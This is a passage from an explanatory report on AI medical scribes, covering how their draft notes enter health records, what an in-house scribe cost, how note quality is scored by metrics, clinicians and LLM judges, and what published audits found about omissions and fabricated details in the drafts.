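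**Links to the transcript.** Some products link each sentence of the draft to the part of the conversation it came from, so the clinician can click to see it. A developer can have the LLM cite transcript lines as it writes, or have a second program match finished sentences to the most similar lines. In the example, "start losartan 50 mg" would link to line 11. "No known drug allergies" would have no link or would link to the doctor's question in line 5, and either should make the clinician suspicious. The links can't reveal an omission, since a missing sentence has no link. They also can't reveal a speech recognition error unless they play the audio. If the recognizer had turned "losartan" into "lisinopril", the note would still match the transcript.

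The table shows two drafts that an LLM could write from the same transcript.

| Section | Draft with typical failures | Draft that keeps to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Dry cough for three weeks, with fever. Asthma. No known drug allergies. | Dry cough for three weeks. Fever: no answer recorded. Allergies: asked, no answer recorded. Ankles swell by evening. Sister has asthma. |
| Objective | Chest clear. Heart sounds normal. No ankle swelling. | Chest clear. |
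| Assessment | Cough, probably due to lisinopril. | Cough, probably due to lisinopril. |
| Plan | Stop lisinopril. Start amlodipine and losartan 50 mg daily. | Stop lisinopril. Start losartan 50 mg once daily. Amlodipine rejected because of ankle swelling. Phone call in four weeks. |

The failed draft reads more like a finished note than the better one does, but it contains errors. It reports a fever because of a wrong speaker label, asthma that the sister has, and heart sounds and normal ankles drawn from phrases common in other notes. The better draft looks patchy because it shows where information is missing, which an LLM will usually do only if the prompt asks. It still lacks the sulfa allergy, the "no" to fever and the dent in the patient's shin, which only the doctor can add.

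### Placing the text in the record

Nearly all of the six primary care scribes produced a note within a minute of the end of a 15-minute visit, and the slowest took 1 minute 40 seconds, so speed is not a major obstacle.

The draft can reach the EHR by copy and paste or through a direct connection. Copying works with any EHR and needs no agreement with its vendor, but it adds a manual step to every visit and a risk of pasting into the wrong patient's chart. Alberta's physicians copy and paste because of an institutional restriction, and those who answered a survey gave workflow integration a median rating of 2.5 out of 5. Vaid and colleagues advise others to start planning a direct connection earlier than they did.

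A direct connection to the EHR can place each section of the note in its own field. It could also update the medication or allergy list, but errors there would do more harm. A wrong sentence in a note may mislead a reader, but a wrong entry of "no known drug allergies" would also keep the EHR from warning the next doctor who prescribes a sulfa drug to a patient allergic to it.

### What Berta cost and who used it

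Two machine learning engineers, one of them part-time, built the core of Berta in about 13 person-months between March and November 2024. Four emergency physicians advised them in weekly meetings. The pace of the rollout depended more on privacy and governance reviews than on programming.

Between November 2024 and July 2025, 197 emergency physicians used Jenkins, the closed-source counterpart, for 21,548 sessions averaging 7.6 minutes. These volunteers made up 13% of the health authority's emergency physicians. Monthly sessions rose from 675 to 5,463 over the pilot and reached about 25,000 in August 2026, after other departments had gained access. By then about 1,700 people had registered, and 738 of them had recorded a session in the previous 30 days.

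The Alberta team's scribe cost an average of less than US$30 per physician per month to run, while commercial subscriptions cost from US$99 to more than US$600. The running cost includes computing and storage but not the people who build, maintain and secure the system. A grant of one million Canadian dollars (about US$730,000) supported the project for two years. Spread over the pilot's users, the grant would add roughly US$410 per physician per month, which would erase most of the savings. Spread over 2,000 users for two years, it would add about US$15. Building a scribe in-house therefore makes financial sense mainly for large organizations, and only if its notes are as good as the commercial ones. The Alberta team did not test whether they were, and the roughly 70 physicians who answered its survey rated documentation quality lowest of all the items.

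Anyone can copy Berta's code and run it, even on a single workstation. By October 2026 the team knew of no other organization that had put it into sustained use.

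## Scoring the quality of a draft note

To test a scribe's notes, researchers need recorded consultations to run the scribe on and a way to score what it writes. They use software to compare drafts with a reference note, ask clinicians to rate them, check them against a list of facts, or have a second LLM grade them, but each method misses errors that matter to patients.

### Public test sets

Clinics rarely record consultations, and those that do can't publish them without exposing their patients. Companies have built large private collections. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists five, the largest of which is Nuance's, with about 802,000 real conversations and their notes. Outsiders can't test other scribes on these collections, so scores that vendors report on their own collections can't be compared with each other.

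Public research relies mainly on three sets, all of them invented or acted. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Set | What it holds | Average conversation | Average note |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-Dialog | 1,701 short exchanges, each with a piece of a note | 142 tokens | 48 tokens |
| PriMock57 | 57 UK primary care consultations, with real clinicians and actors as patients | 1,489 tokens | 161 tokens |
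| ACI-Bench | 207 role-played US visits | 1,302 tokens | 490 tokens |

MTS-Dialog's conversations are the least like those in a clinic. Its writers started from a section of a note and invented a conversation that would lead to it, so the conversation contains little that a scribe should leave out. ACI-Bench supplied the full conversations for the MEDIQA-Chat competition. In 112 of its visits, the doctor and patient only talk to each other. In 55, the doctor also gives spoken commands to a virtual assistant, and in 40, the doctor dictates remarks to a scribe before or after the visit.

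The ACI-Bench visits began as material for marketing demonstrations, and they are somewhat easier than real ones. Yim and colleagues compared 20 of them with 163 real family medicine visits. The real conversations averaged 141 sentences, compared with 80 for ACI-Bench, and the real notes were about 40% longer. Annotators had also deleted most of what the conversation did not support from the ACI-Bench notes, such as invented blood pressure readings, so a scribe tested on this set does not need the patient's record.

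The notes supplied with these sets are a poor standard for scoring drafts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 of them against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy, and some notes turned a doctor's guess ("I think you've got a little contusion") into a firm diagnosis. The check was strict, since it counted omissions that a clinician may have made on purpose to keep a note short. Still, a scribe that recorded those facts correctly would lose points for not matching the reference.

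### Counting shared words and concepts

The cheapest scores come from programs that compare a draft with a reference note. ROUGE counts shared words. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report each as an F1 score:

precision = shared words / words in the draft

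recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERTScore is meant to credit similar meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and the program matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other text. The usual models can process only 512 word pieces at a time, so Yim and colleagues had to score notes section by section.

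Yim and colleagues also introduced MEDCON, which compares only the medical concepts in the two notes. It identifies them by looking up terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a large US thesaurus, then calculates an F1 score on the two sets of concepts. It does not record whether a note affirms or denies a concept.

Suppose the doctor in the earlier example had also asked about chest pain, the patient had said no, and the reference note read: "Patient denies chest pain. Lungs clear. Stop lisinopril, start losartan." The table scores three drafts against this note, counting chest pain, lungs and the two drugs as the medical concepts.

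| Draft | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports chest pain. Lungs clear. Stop lisinopril, start losartan. | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No chest pain. Lungs clear. Switch from lisinopril to losartan. | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Lungs clear. Stop lisinopril, start losartan. | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The draft that reverses the patient's answer gets the best ROUGE scores and a perfect MEDCON score. The second draft is correct but gets the worst ROUGE scores because its wording differs from the reference. BERTScore would probably rate the reversed draft highly too, since nine of its ten words match the reference and "reports" and "denies" appear in similar sentences.

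The same weakness shows in whole notes. As a baseline, Yim and colleagues had a program answer each test conversation with the training-set note whose conversation looked most similar. These notes, which were about other patients, scored 43.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while notes written by text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 41.1. MEDCON scored the notes about other patients lower, at 33.3 against 47.4. But the entire transcript, submitted as the note, scored 55.7 on MEDCON, almost as high as GPT-4's 57.8.

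Scores like these can also understate a difference that is obvious to a doctor. In the WangLab entry to MEDIQA-Chat, only about three points separated GPT-4 from the fine-tuned model, even though the residents almost never preferred the fine-tuned model's notes. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also reports that ROUGE and BERTScore correlate poorly with clinicians' ratings of medical text.

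### Asking clinicians to rate the note

Human raters usually score notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which predates AI scribes. They give a note 1 to 5 points on each of nine qualities, based on whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent, for a total of 9 to 45. Studies of AI scribes often use a modified version with ten items and a maximum of 50, which adds freedom from hallucination and from bias.

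The scale's developers found good agreement between raters, but others have not always reproduced it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues, in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency department notes, half of them written by human scribes. The two raters' totals were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.07), and one note got 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. The raters were experienced emergency staff, but nobody had trained them to use the scale, and they spent only two to four minutes on each note. One rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy, reasoning that nobody can judge accuracy without having been at the consultation. This objection is fair and applies to any study that gives raters the note without the recording or transcript.

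Measured agreement between raters also depends on the statistic. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, two residents rated each of 31 summaries, and 62% of their paired ratings were identical. But the average weighted kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This can happen when most ratings are 4s and 5s, because two raters who rarely give other scores will often match by chance. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study of the vendor Suki's own product, reports high agreement on every item in three of five specialties. It used RWG, which compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread of random scores, so it is high whenever all the raters score near the top.

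Many scores are near the maximum, which makes products hard to tell apart. Five of the seven scribes in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, where the researchers deliberately chose difficult visits, the mean was 36.2. It is unclear from these scores whether the scribes, the visits or the raters account for most of the difference.

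### Eleven scribes against eighteen clinicians

A fairer comparison has the same raters score human and AI notes of the same visit without knowing which is which. Reddy and colleagues from the US Veterans Health Administration published the largest study of this kind in April 2026. They recorded five primary care visits with trained actors as patients. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers (physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers). Thirty blinded raters scored the notes on the ten-item scale.

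The human notes scored higher in all five cases. According to epocrates, the gap was largest for a patient with acute low back pain whose recording had background noise, where the human notes scored 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. That gap is not typical. Across all cases, the largest gaps on single items were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organization and 1.03 for usefulness, as HealthDay (2026) reported. If no other item had a gap above 1.03, the average gap in the total score can't have been much more than ten points.

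The design handles rater disagreement well because a strict rater marks down both AI and human notes, but it has other limits. The Hospitalist reports that each case had only three human notes, that contracts barred the researchers from interpreting results for individual vendors, and that no professional scribes took part. Two of the recordings had accented speech and one had speakers in masks, so some of the gap probably comes from speech recognition rather than note-writing. The raters scored the AI drafts before any clinician had edited them.

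The human notes may also have been better than the ones clinicians write on a working day, since the note-takers weren't seeing patients at the time. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with clinicians' notes from current practice for the same appointments and found the opposite, with the AI notes scoring 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did better on thoroughness and organization, two of the items on which AI notes did worst in the Veterans study, and slightly worse on accuracy. With only 18 pairs of notes, this is weak evidence that AI notes are better, but it does suggest that a comparison with clinicians' notes is hard to interpret without knowing how much time the clinicians had.

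### Checking a list of facts

Raters disagree less when they have something specific to check. The PriMock57 team proposed consultation checklists in 2022 because its expert evaluators had disagreed so much. Someone lists the facts established in the consultation, and the rater marks each one as present in the note or missing. A later method, MED-OMIT, also weighted each fact by importance.

The visit with the coughing patient contains nine facts: a dry cough for three weeks, no fever, a sulfa allergy, a clear chest, a sister with asthma, lisinopril as the likely cause, ankles that swell by evening, losartan in place of amlodipine, and a call in four weeks. The better of the two drafts shown earlier includes seven. It omits the lack of fever and the sulfa allergy, which never reached the transcript.

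The score depends on what the checklist is made from. If the evaluator makes it from the transcript, as researchers often do, it leaves out the allergy because the transcript does. The checklist then has only seven facts, and the same draft scores seven out of seven. A checklist made from the audio would include the allergy, and one made by somebody in the room would also include the dent in the patient's shin.

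Some disagreement remains with checklists when people have to decide which facts matter. Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the same details by importance without guidance, and they agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although for a different pair of models. Error counts also depend heavily on the standard reviewers apply.

### LLMs as judges

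Human rating is slow, so developers and hospitals increasingly have a second LLM do it. One approach gives the model the same form that a human rater would fill in. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and the EHR vendor Epic built a form for this purpose, the PDSQI-9, by adapting the PDQI-9 to text written by LLMs. They dropped the items on being up to date and consistent, and added items on citing the source of each fact and on stigmatizing language. The form is meant for summaries of a patient's existing records, not notes of a conversation.

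*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports that seven trained physicians agreed well when they used the instrument, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect. That figure is for the average of several raters. By the standard conversion, it implies about 0.5 for a single rater, which is the relevant figure if a hospital has one doctor score its notes. The researchers had also instructed the LLMs that wrote the summaries to put errors into many of them, and raters agree more easily when some texts are plainly bad. Each rating took about ten minutes.

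Croxford and colleagues then gave the form to several LLMs. The best was OpenAI's o3-mini, whose median rating over seven runs had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the median rating of the seven doctors. Each rating took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. This is good evidence that an LLM can sort good summaries from bad ones about as a group of doctors would, but much weaker evidence that it would notice one missing allergy in an otherwise good note.

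Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges give a lower score to a note that contains an error. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from the copy in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. They then asked the judges to score both notes against the transcript and measured the share of pairs in which the flawed copy scored lower, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

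Eight versions of the judge differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the answer was yes/no or a score out of ten, and whether the judge was asked once or eight times. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Judges built on a Gemini model showed the same gap.

The results were worse without a clean copy to compare against, as in a hospital, which has only one note per visit. Among the versions that gave a score, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect notes, hardly better than flagging at random. The yes/no versions that asked about completeness caught 40% to 42% of the omissions but also flagged 32% of the perfect notes.

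Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission, unlike an invented finding, leaves no words in the note for the model to compare with the transcript. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimization barely helped. It did help to have the LLM first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, much as a human does with a checklist. A judge that was given the list but still asked for one overall score gained about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact.

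Two methods can flag notes with omissions. A multi-step pipeline caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt to a model that could reason before answering caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the price. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found an omission in 15.4% of notes. If 150 of every 1,000 notes have an omission, the pipeline would catch 37 of them, miss 113, and wrongly flag 23 complete notes. The long prompt would catch 55, miss 95, and wrongly flag 53 complete notes.

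Even that is optimistic for real use, because on notes from commercial products the long prompt's cutoff flagged 44% of those in which a review panel had found nothing wrong. A hospital would have to set its own cutoff. Neither method was much use when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, for instance when the examination section left out a finding that the assessment relied on.

These results should be read with caution. The lead author works at Composo, which runs its own LLM judge, although that judge did badly in the tests too. The pipeline also lists facts from the transcript, much as the researchers did to build the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. However, a cruder checklist method with different prompts did about as well at telling the paired notes apart. A physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed,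 but that physician co-wrote the paper. The main finding, that ordinary judges miss omissions, doesn't depend on the pipeline and is much firmer.

### What a buyer can learn from each method

When a vendor quotes any of these scores, the first things to ask are which visits it used and what the raters or programs had available to compare the notes with.

| Method | What a buyer can learn | What stays unknown |
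|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, BERTScore, MEDCON | Whether a new version of a scribe writes very differently from the old one on the same visits | Whether the notes are true |
| PDQI-9 ratings | Which notes of the same visit the same blinded raters prefer | How a product compares with one scored in another study; accuracy, if raters had no recording |
| Fact checklist | Which facts are missing, by name | Invented content, readability, and anything absent from the list |
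| Ordinary LLM judge | Where a note may contradict or go beyond the transcript, for every note at low cost | Omissions, and errors already in the transcript |
| LLM judge with a fact list | Some of the important omissions | Most omissions |

A hospital can learn more from running its own small test than from any published score. It could record 30 acted visits with the accents, noise and specialties of its clinics, run three products on the recordings and have a clinician also write a note for each visit. Two trained raters, blinded to the source of each note, would then score all 120 notes using the audio and a checklist. At ten minutes per rating, scoring would take 40 hours of clinicians' time, which would cost little compared with a contract for hundreds of physicians.

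## Finding the errors in draft notes

Auditors go through draft notes and sort each error, usually into one of four classes, to learn which mistakes doctors will have to catch. A hospital can't tell this from a scribe's average score.

An omission is relevant information missing from the note. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five scribes on recordings of acted visits. In one visit a pregnant patient reported an aspirin allergy, and two of the scribes left it out.

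An addition is content in the note that the consultation does not support, and fabrications are the main kind. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues describe a patient with chest pain whose answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Wrong output means the note records something from the consultation incorrectly. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians to report errors in their own drafts. One draft presented the results of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as those of an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart).

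Irrelevant or misplaced text is accurate but does not belong in the note or is in the wrong part of it. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a doctor who tested a scribe complained that the note gave too much space to steroid injections that didn't matter.

The error classes overlap. In the failed draft for the woman with the cough, "No known drug allergies" leaves out her sulfa allergy and adds a denial she never made. One auditor could count that as an omission, another as an addition, and a third as two errors.

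### Three scribes on the same 142 consultations

The most detailed of these audits is *One note in three*, from August 2026. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes, labeled A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were the PriMock57 set and 45 came from ACI-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, 30 of them with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received the audio, and Scribe A received the transcript. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation from different templates, which brought the total for all three scribes to 565.

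LLMs then looked for errors in two stages. In the discovery stage, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The team intended this stage to flag too many errors, and it produced 13,678 candidates. The model rated 5,898 of them as important enough to send to the next stage.

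In the refutation stage, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received the full note, the full transcript and one candidate error. The researchers told both models to reject the candidate if they had any defensible reason to, for instance because the scribe had paraphrased the conversation, drawn a justified inference or made a clinically unimportant mistake. When the two disagreed, a third model decided. About one in ten candidates, 618 in total, passed this stage.

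At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several passes could find the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 verified findings represent about 265 distinct errors. They graded 476 of the findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change the patient's care. That share is high partly because the earlier stages had already removed most minor errors.

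Some of these errors would be less common in a hospital. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so they had no source for a name that was inaudible on the recording. Excluding invented identities and calendar dates, 24.8% of notes still had a verified error. Neither figure predicts the error rate of a scribe connected to the EHR, because a record might not prevent every invented identity or date, and it might prevent other errors.

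The rate also depends on the consultations. It was 43.4% for notes on PriMock57, 28.3% for ACI-Bench and 17% for the consultations the team had written, so the traps planted in the team's consultations did not inflate the total. The rates by scribe were 21.3% for A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. These are a poor basis for ranking the scribes, because A started from a transcript and so avoided speech recognition errors, and B and C swap places when invented identities and dates are excluded.

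### What the scribes got wrong

The table shows the five largest groups of errors and one small group that did not fit the existing classes.

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C | The patient's ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
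| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | A | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note held only the advice |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C | A rash discussed by telephone became an examination finding |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A, B | A splint that the doctor had rejected became "applied" |

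In one visit, a doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe recorded half that dose. In another, the scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names sound alike, so the speech recognizer may have caused the error.

Where the recording left a gap, the scribes filled it with specific details instead of marking it. One patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as a 32-year-old woman, and the false aspirin allergy came about in the same way. In a hospital, a connected EHR would supply the patient's name, but a scribe could still make up any answer that was inaudible.

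Only Scribe A dropped diagnoses, and it did so with both of its templates, so the cause is probably its note format. The vendor may be able to fix that fairly easily. Until it does, the next doctor to open such a note would find a plan without the diagnosis behind it.

Physical examinations recorded for telephone calls are harder to excuse. In one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally happen at this point but wasn't possible. Scribe C still produced a physical examination section describing the rash. A later reader would think a clinician had seen the rash, when someone had only described it over the phone. Fox and colleagues can't give a rate for this error because they don't know how many of the 142 consultations were remote.

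The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The doctor proposed it, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the spica as applied. Two errors from a single visit can't show how often this happens, but a scribe could make the same mistake with the amlodipine that the doctor in the cough example proposed and then rejected. Scribes in the audit made similar errors with other things that had been discussed but hadn't happened. Scribe C recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the patient still had to book it, and in another visit it recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

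### Who checked the LLMs

The audit needed a human check because a model had proposed all the candidates and done half of the refuting. A physician among the authors judged 30 candidates without knowing which had survived, and agreed with 20 of the 21 that had. A clinician who had no part in the study agreed with all 12 in a different sample.

However, both clinicians also accepted every candidate they saw that the panel had rejected, 13 in all. Together they turned down only one of 46 candidates. Nearly all the candidates may have been real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. The check is decent evidence that few of the 618 findings are false alarms, although the samples were small. It does not support the panel's rejections. In one rejected case, a doctor had explained what a meningitis rash looks like, and the scribe wrote the note as if the patient had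 one. The independent clinician graded that error as critical.

The audit probably missed other errors too, since nobody reviewed the 7,780 candidates that the first model had rated unimportant. All the consultations were in English and either acted or invented, whereas real visits are longer and messier. Fox and colleagues ran the panel only once, so they don't know how much its verdicts would vary between runs.

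The authors work at Composo, which sells evaluation software, so they benefit commercially when buyers worry about errors. They used none of the company's products in the audit, and they published the prompts, findings and code. They withheld the scribes' names and notes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

### Changing only the reviewer's instructions

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the count depended on the reviewers' instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same settings and evidence. They now told it to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

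| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient toward the candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, the share of candidate errors that were verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and nearly every note had a verified error. The model kept all 134 errors that the strict panel had verified in this sample and added 889 more. Much of the increase came from matters of convention, such as text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel verified 4.3% of candidates and the lenient review verified 88.5%.

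Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude's verdicts hardly changed the result, so using a panel did little to make the count less dependent on one strict reviewer.

The strict rate of 31.3% is best read as a minimum for errors that are hard to dispute, and the lenient rate of 96.5% as the share of notes in which a fussy colleague would change something. The two clinicians readily accepted rejected candidates, which suggests that an ordinary clinician's rate would be somewhere above the strict one. More human reviewers might not settle the question. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

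Vendors' own researchers have also found that error rates depend on how notes are checked. According to Fox and colleagues, a team at one vendor cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by accepting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Two vendors could therefore report error rates of 24% and 6% for equally good scribes.

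Hospitals can at least apply the same standard to every product they are considering. The audit's model calls cost about $530 in total, and anyone can run the published code on new recordings. The sample has to be large, though, because with 115 notes the confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two scribes whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

### What other auditors counted

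Error rates in other audits range from about 1% to 70%, largely because the auditors counted different things. The lowest comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who have ties to a scribe vendor. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 50 doctors compared 450 LLM-written notes with PriMock57 transcripts, sentence by sentence. The table compares these results with the others, including those of *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the vendor Suki's study of its own scribe.

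| Audit | Notes | Who looked for errors | Result | Authors tied to a scribe vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, by two scribes, from scripted visits | Residents who had just read the doctor's part | At least one error in 70% of notes | No |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, by five scribes, from acted visits | Researchers with a list of key facts | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong | No |
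| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The physicians who had seen the patients | Omission in 18% of notes, fabrication in 11.5% | No |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, by an LLM, from acted visits | Two doctors per note, with a senior doctor to settle disputes | 1.47% of note sentences fabricated, 3.45% of transcript sentences wrongly left out | Yes |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* | 97, by one scribe, from real visits | Two blinded clinicians per note | Fabrication in 31% of notes | Yes |
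| Bergman and colleagues | AI notes on 385 simulated visits | An automated reviewer, then clinicians | Error in 24.4% or 6.2% of notes | Yes |

The 1.47% is a share of sentences, which makes it look small beside the 31%. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so the rate amounts to 0.42 fabricated sentences per note. At most 42% of notes had one, and probably fewer, because some would have had several. The 3.45% amounts to 3.8 omissions per note. These doctors also started from accurate transcripts, so their counts exclude speech recognition errors.

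Fabrications are rarer than omissions but more likely to be dangerous. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors judged that 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions could change the diagnosis or treatment. Omissions were so much more common that serious ones still outnumbered serious fabrications by 286 to 84. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot at the University of California, Davis, nine notes contained a fabrication that the physician rated as a serious risk, and seven contained such an omission. One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, and another left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue.

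In total, 5.3% of the notes in that pilot had an error that posed a serious risk. The pilot is the best evidence among these audits of how scribes perform in an ordinary clinic, but it probably undercounts omissions. The physicians reviewed their drafts without a transcript, typically about four hours after the visit, so they would have missed the omission of anything they had forgotten themselves.

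Anderson and colleagues found that errors differed widely between scribes. Only 35.8% of the key facts were recorded correctly by all five scribes, and only 4.3% were missed or garbled by all five. The only free scribe in the test got 46.1% of the facts wrong or left them out, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the four commercial ones. The free scribe also made the only error that the researchers thought could kill a patient. A doctor decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis at once and start a named antibiotic, but the note listed admission as something to consider and delayed antibiotics until tests confirmed an infection.

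The same team compared the transcripts with the notes and found that only about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the notes. The LLMs evidently corrected or left out many of the recognizers' mistakes. This is reassuring about small transcription errors, but not about answers that are missing from the transcript altogether.

Error rates can also change quickly. Asgari and colleagues rewrote the prompt and cut the serious omissions in a set of 25 notes from 24 to 10 and the serious fabrications from 4 to 1. When they had the LLM extract the facts from the transcript before writing, the same counts rose to 47 and 25. Listing facts first helps LLM judges find omissions, but here it made the notes worse. An audit of last year's version of a scribe may therefore be a poor guide to the current version's error rates.

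### Why omissions range from 23% to 86% of errors

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in Fox and colleagues' audit. Biro and colleagues tested two scribes, and omissions made up 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues found a share of 76.3%. The highest of these shares, 86.3%, comes from a 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write notes from transcripts.

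Much of the variation in error counts comes from how reviewers look for missing information. Kernberg and Anderson both checked notes against a list of facts, so every missing fact counted as an error, including those many doctors would leave out on purpose. Kernberg and colleagues counted 23.6 errors per case.

The panel in *One note in three* had the opposite bias. It was told to reject anything debatable, and whether a fact needed to be in the note is a matter of judgment, while a wrong drug dose is easy to check. The panel verified 24.6% of the candidate fabrications and 6.1% of the candidate omissions. If it had verified both at the fabrication rate, the 1,284 candidate omissions would have yielded about 316 verified errors instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest class.

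Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5, which had already served on the panel, re-examine 40 rejected omissions. It judged the missing fact unimportant or not required in that kind of note in 26 cases, and found the fact elsewhere in the note in ten. The panel accepted a mention anywhere in the note, but one widely used auditing scheme counts a fact as omitted if it is missing from the section where it belongs. Under that scheme, a sulfa allergy that appears only in the middle of the history would be an omission.

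Differences between products account for some of the spread. In Biro and colleagues' study, the same reviewers applied the same rules to two scribes and found 55 omissions among 66 errors for the first and 33 among 61 for the second. The second had 15 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text, against 4 for the first. The type of input also matters. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with visual as well as audio input made 36 errors of wrong content and only 10 omissions in simulated medication histories.

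An omission share is also a poor guide to safety because it rises when a scribe makes fewer errors of other kinds. A scribe with three omissions and one fabrication per note has an omission share of 75%. If the vendor eliminates the fabrication, the share rises to 100%, although the notes are better. The share of notes with an omission is easier to interpret, and Taylor's 18% is close to Fox's 15.4%. Because their methods differ so much, the similarity may be partly luck.

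### Are AI drafts worse than clinicians' own notes?

Clinicians' notes have errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that they contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. *For the record* cites a nursing study in which half of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were never recorded. It is hard to judge an error rate for AI drafts unless the same reviewers also check human notes, and Fox and colleagues had no human notes for comparison.

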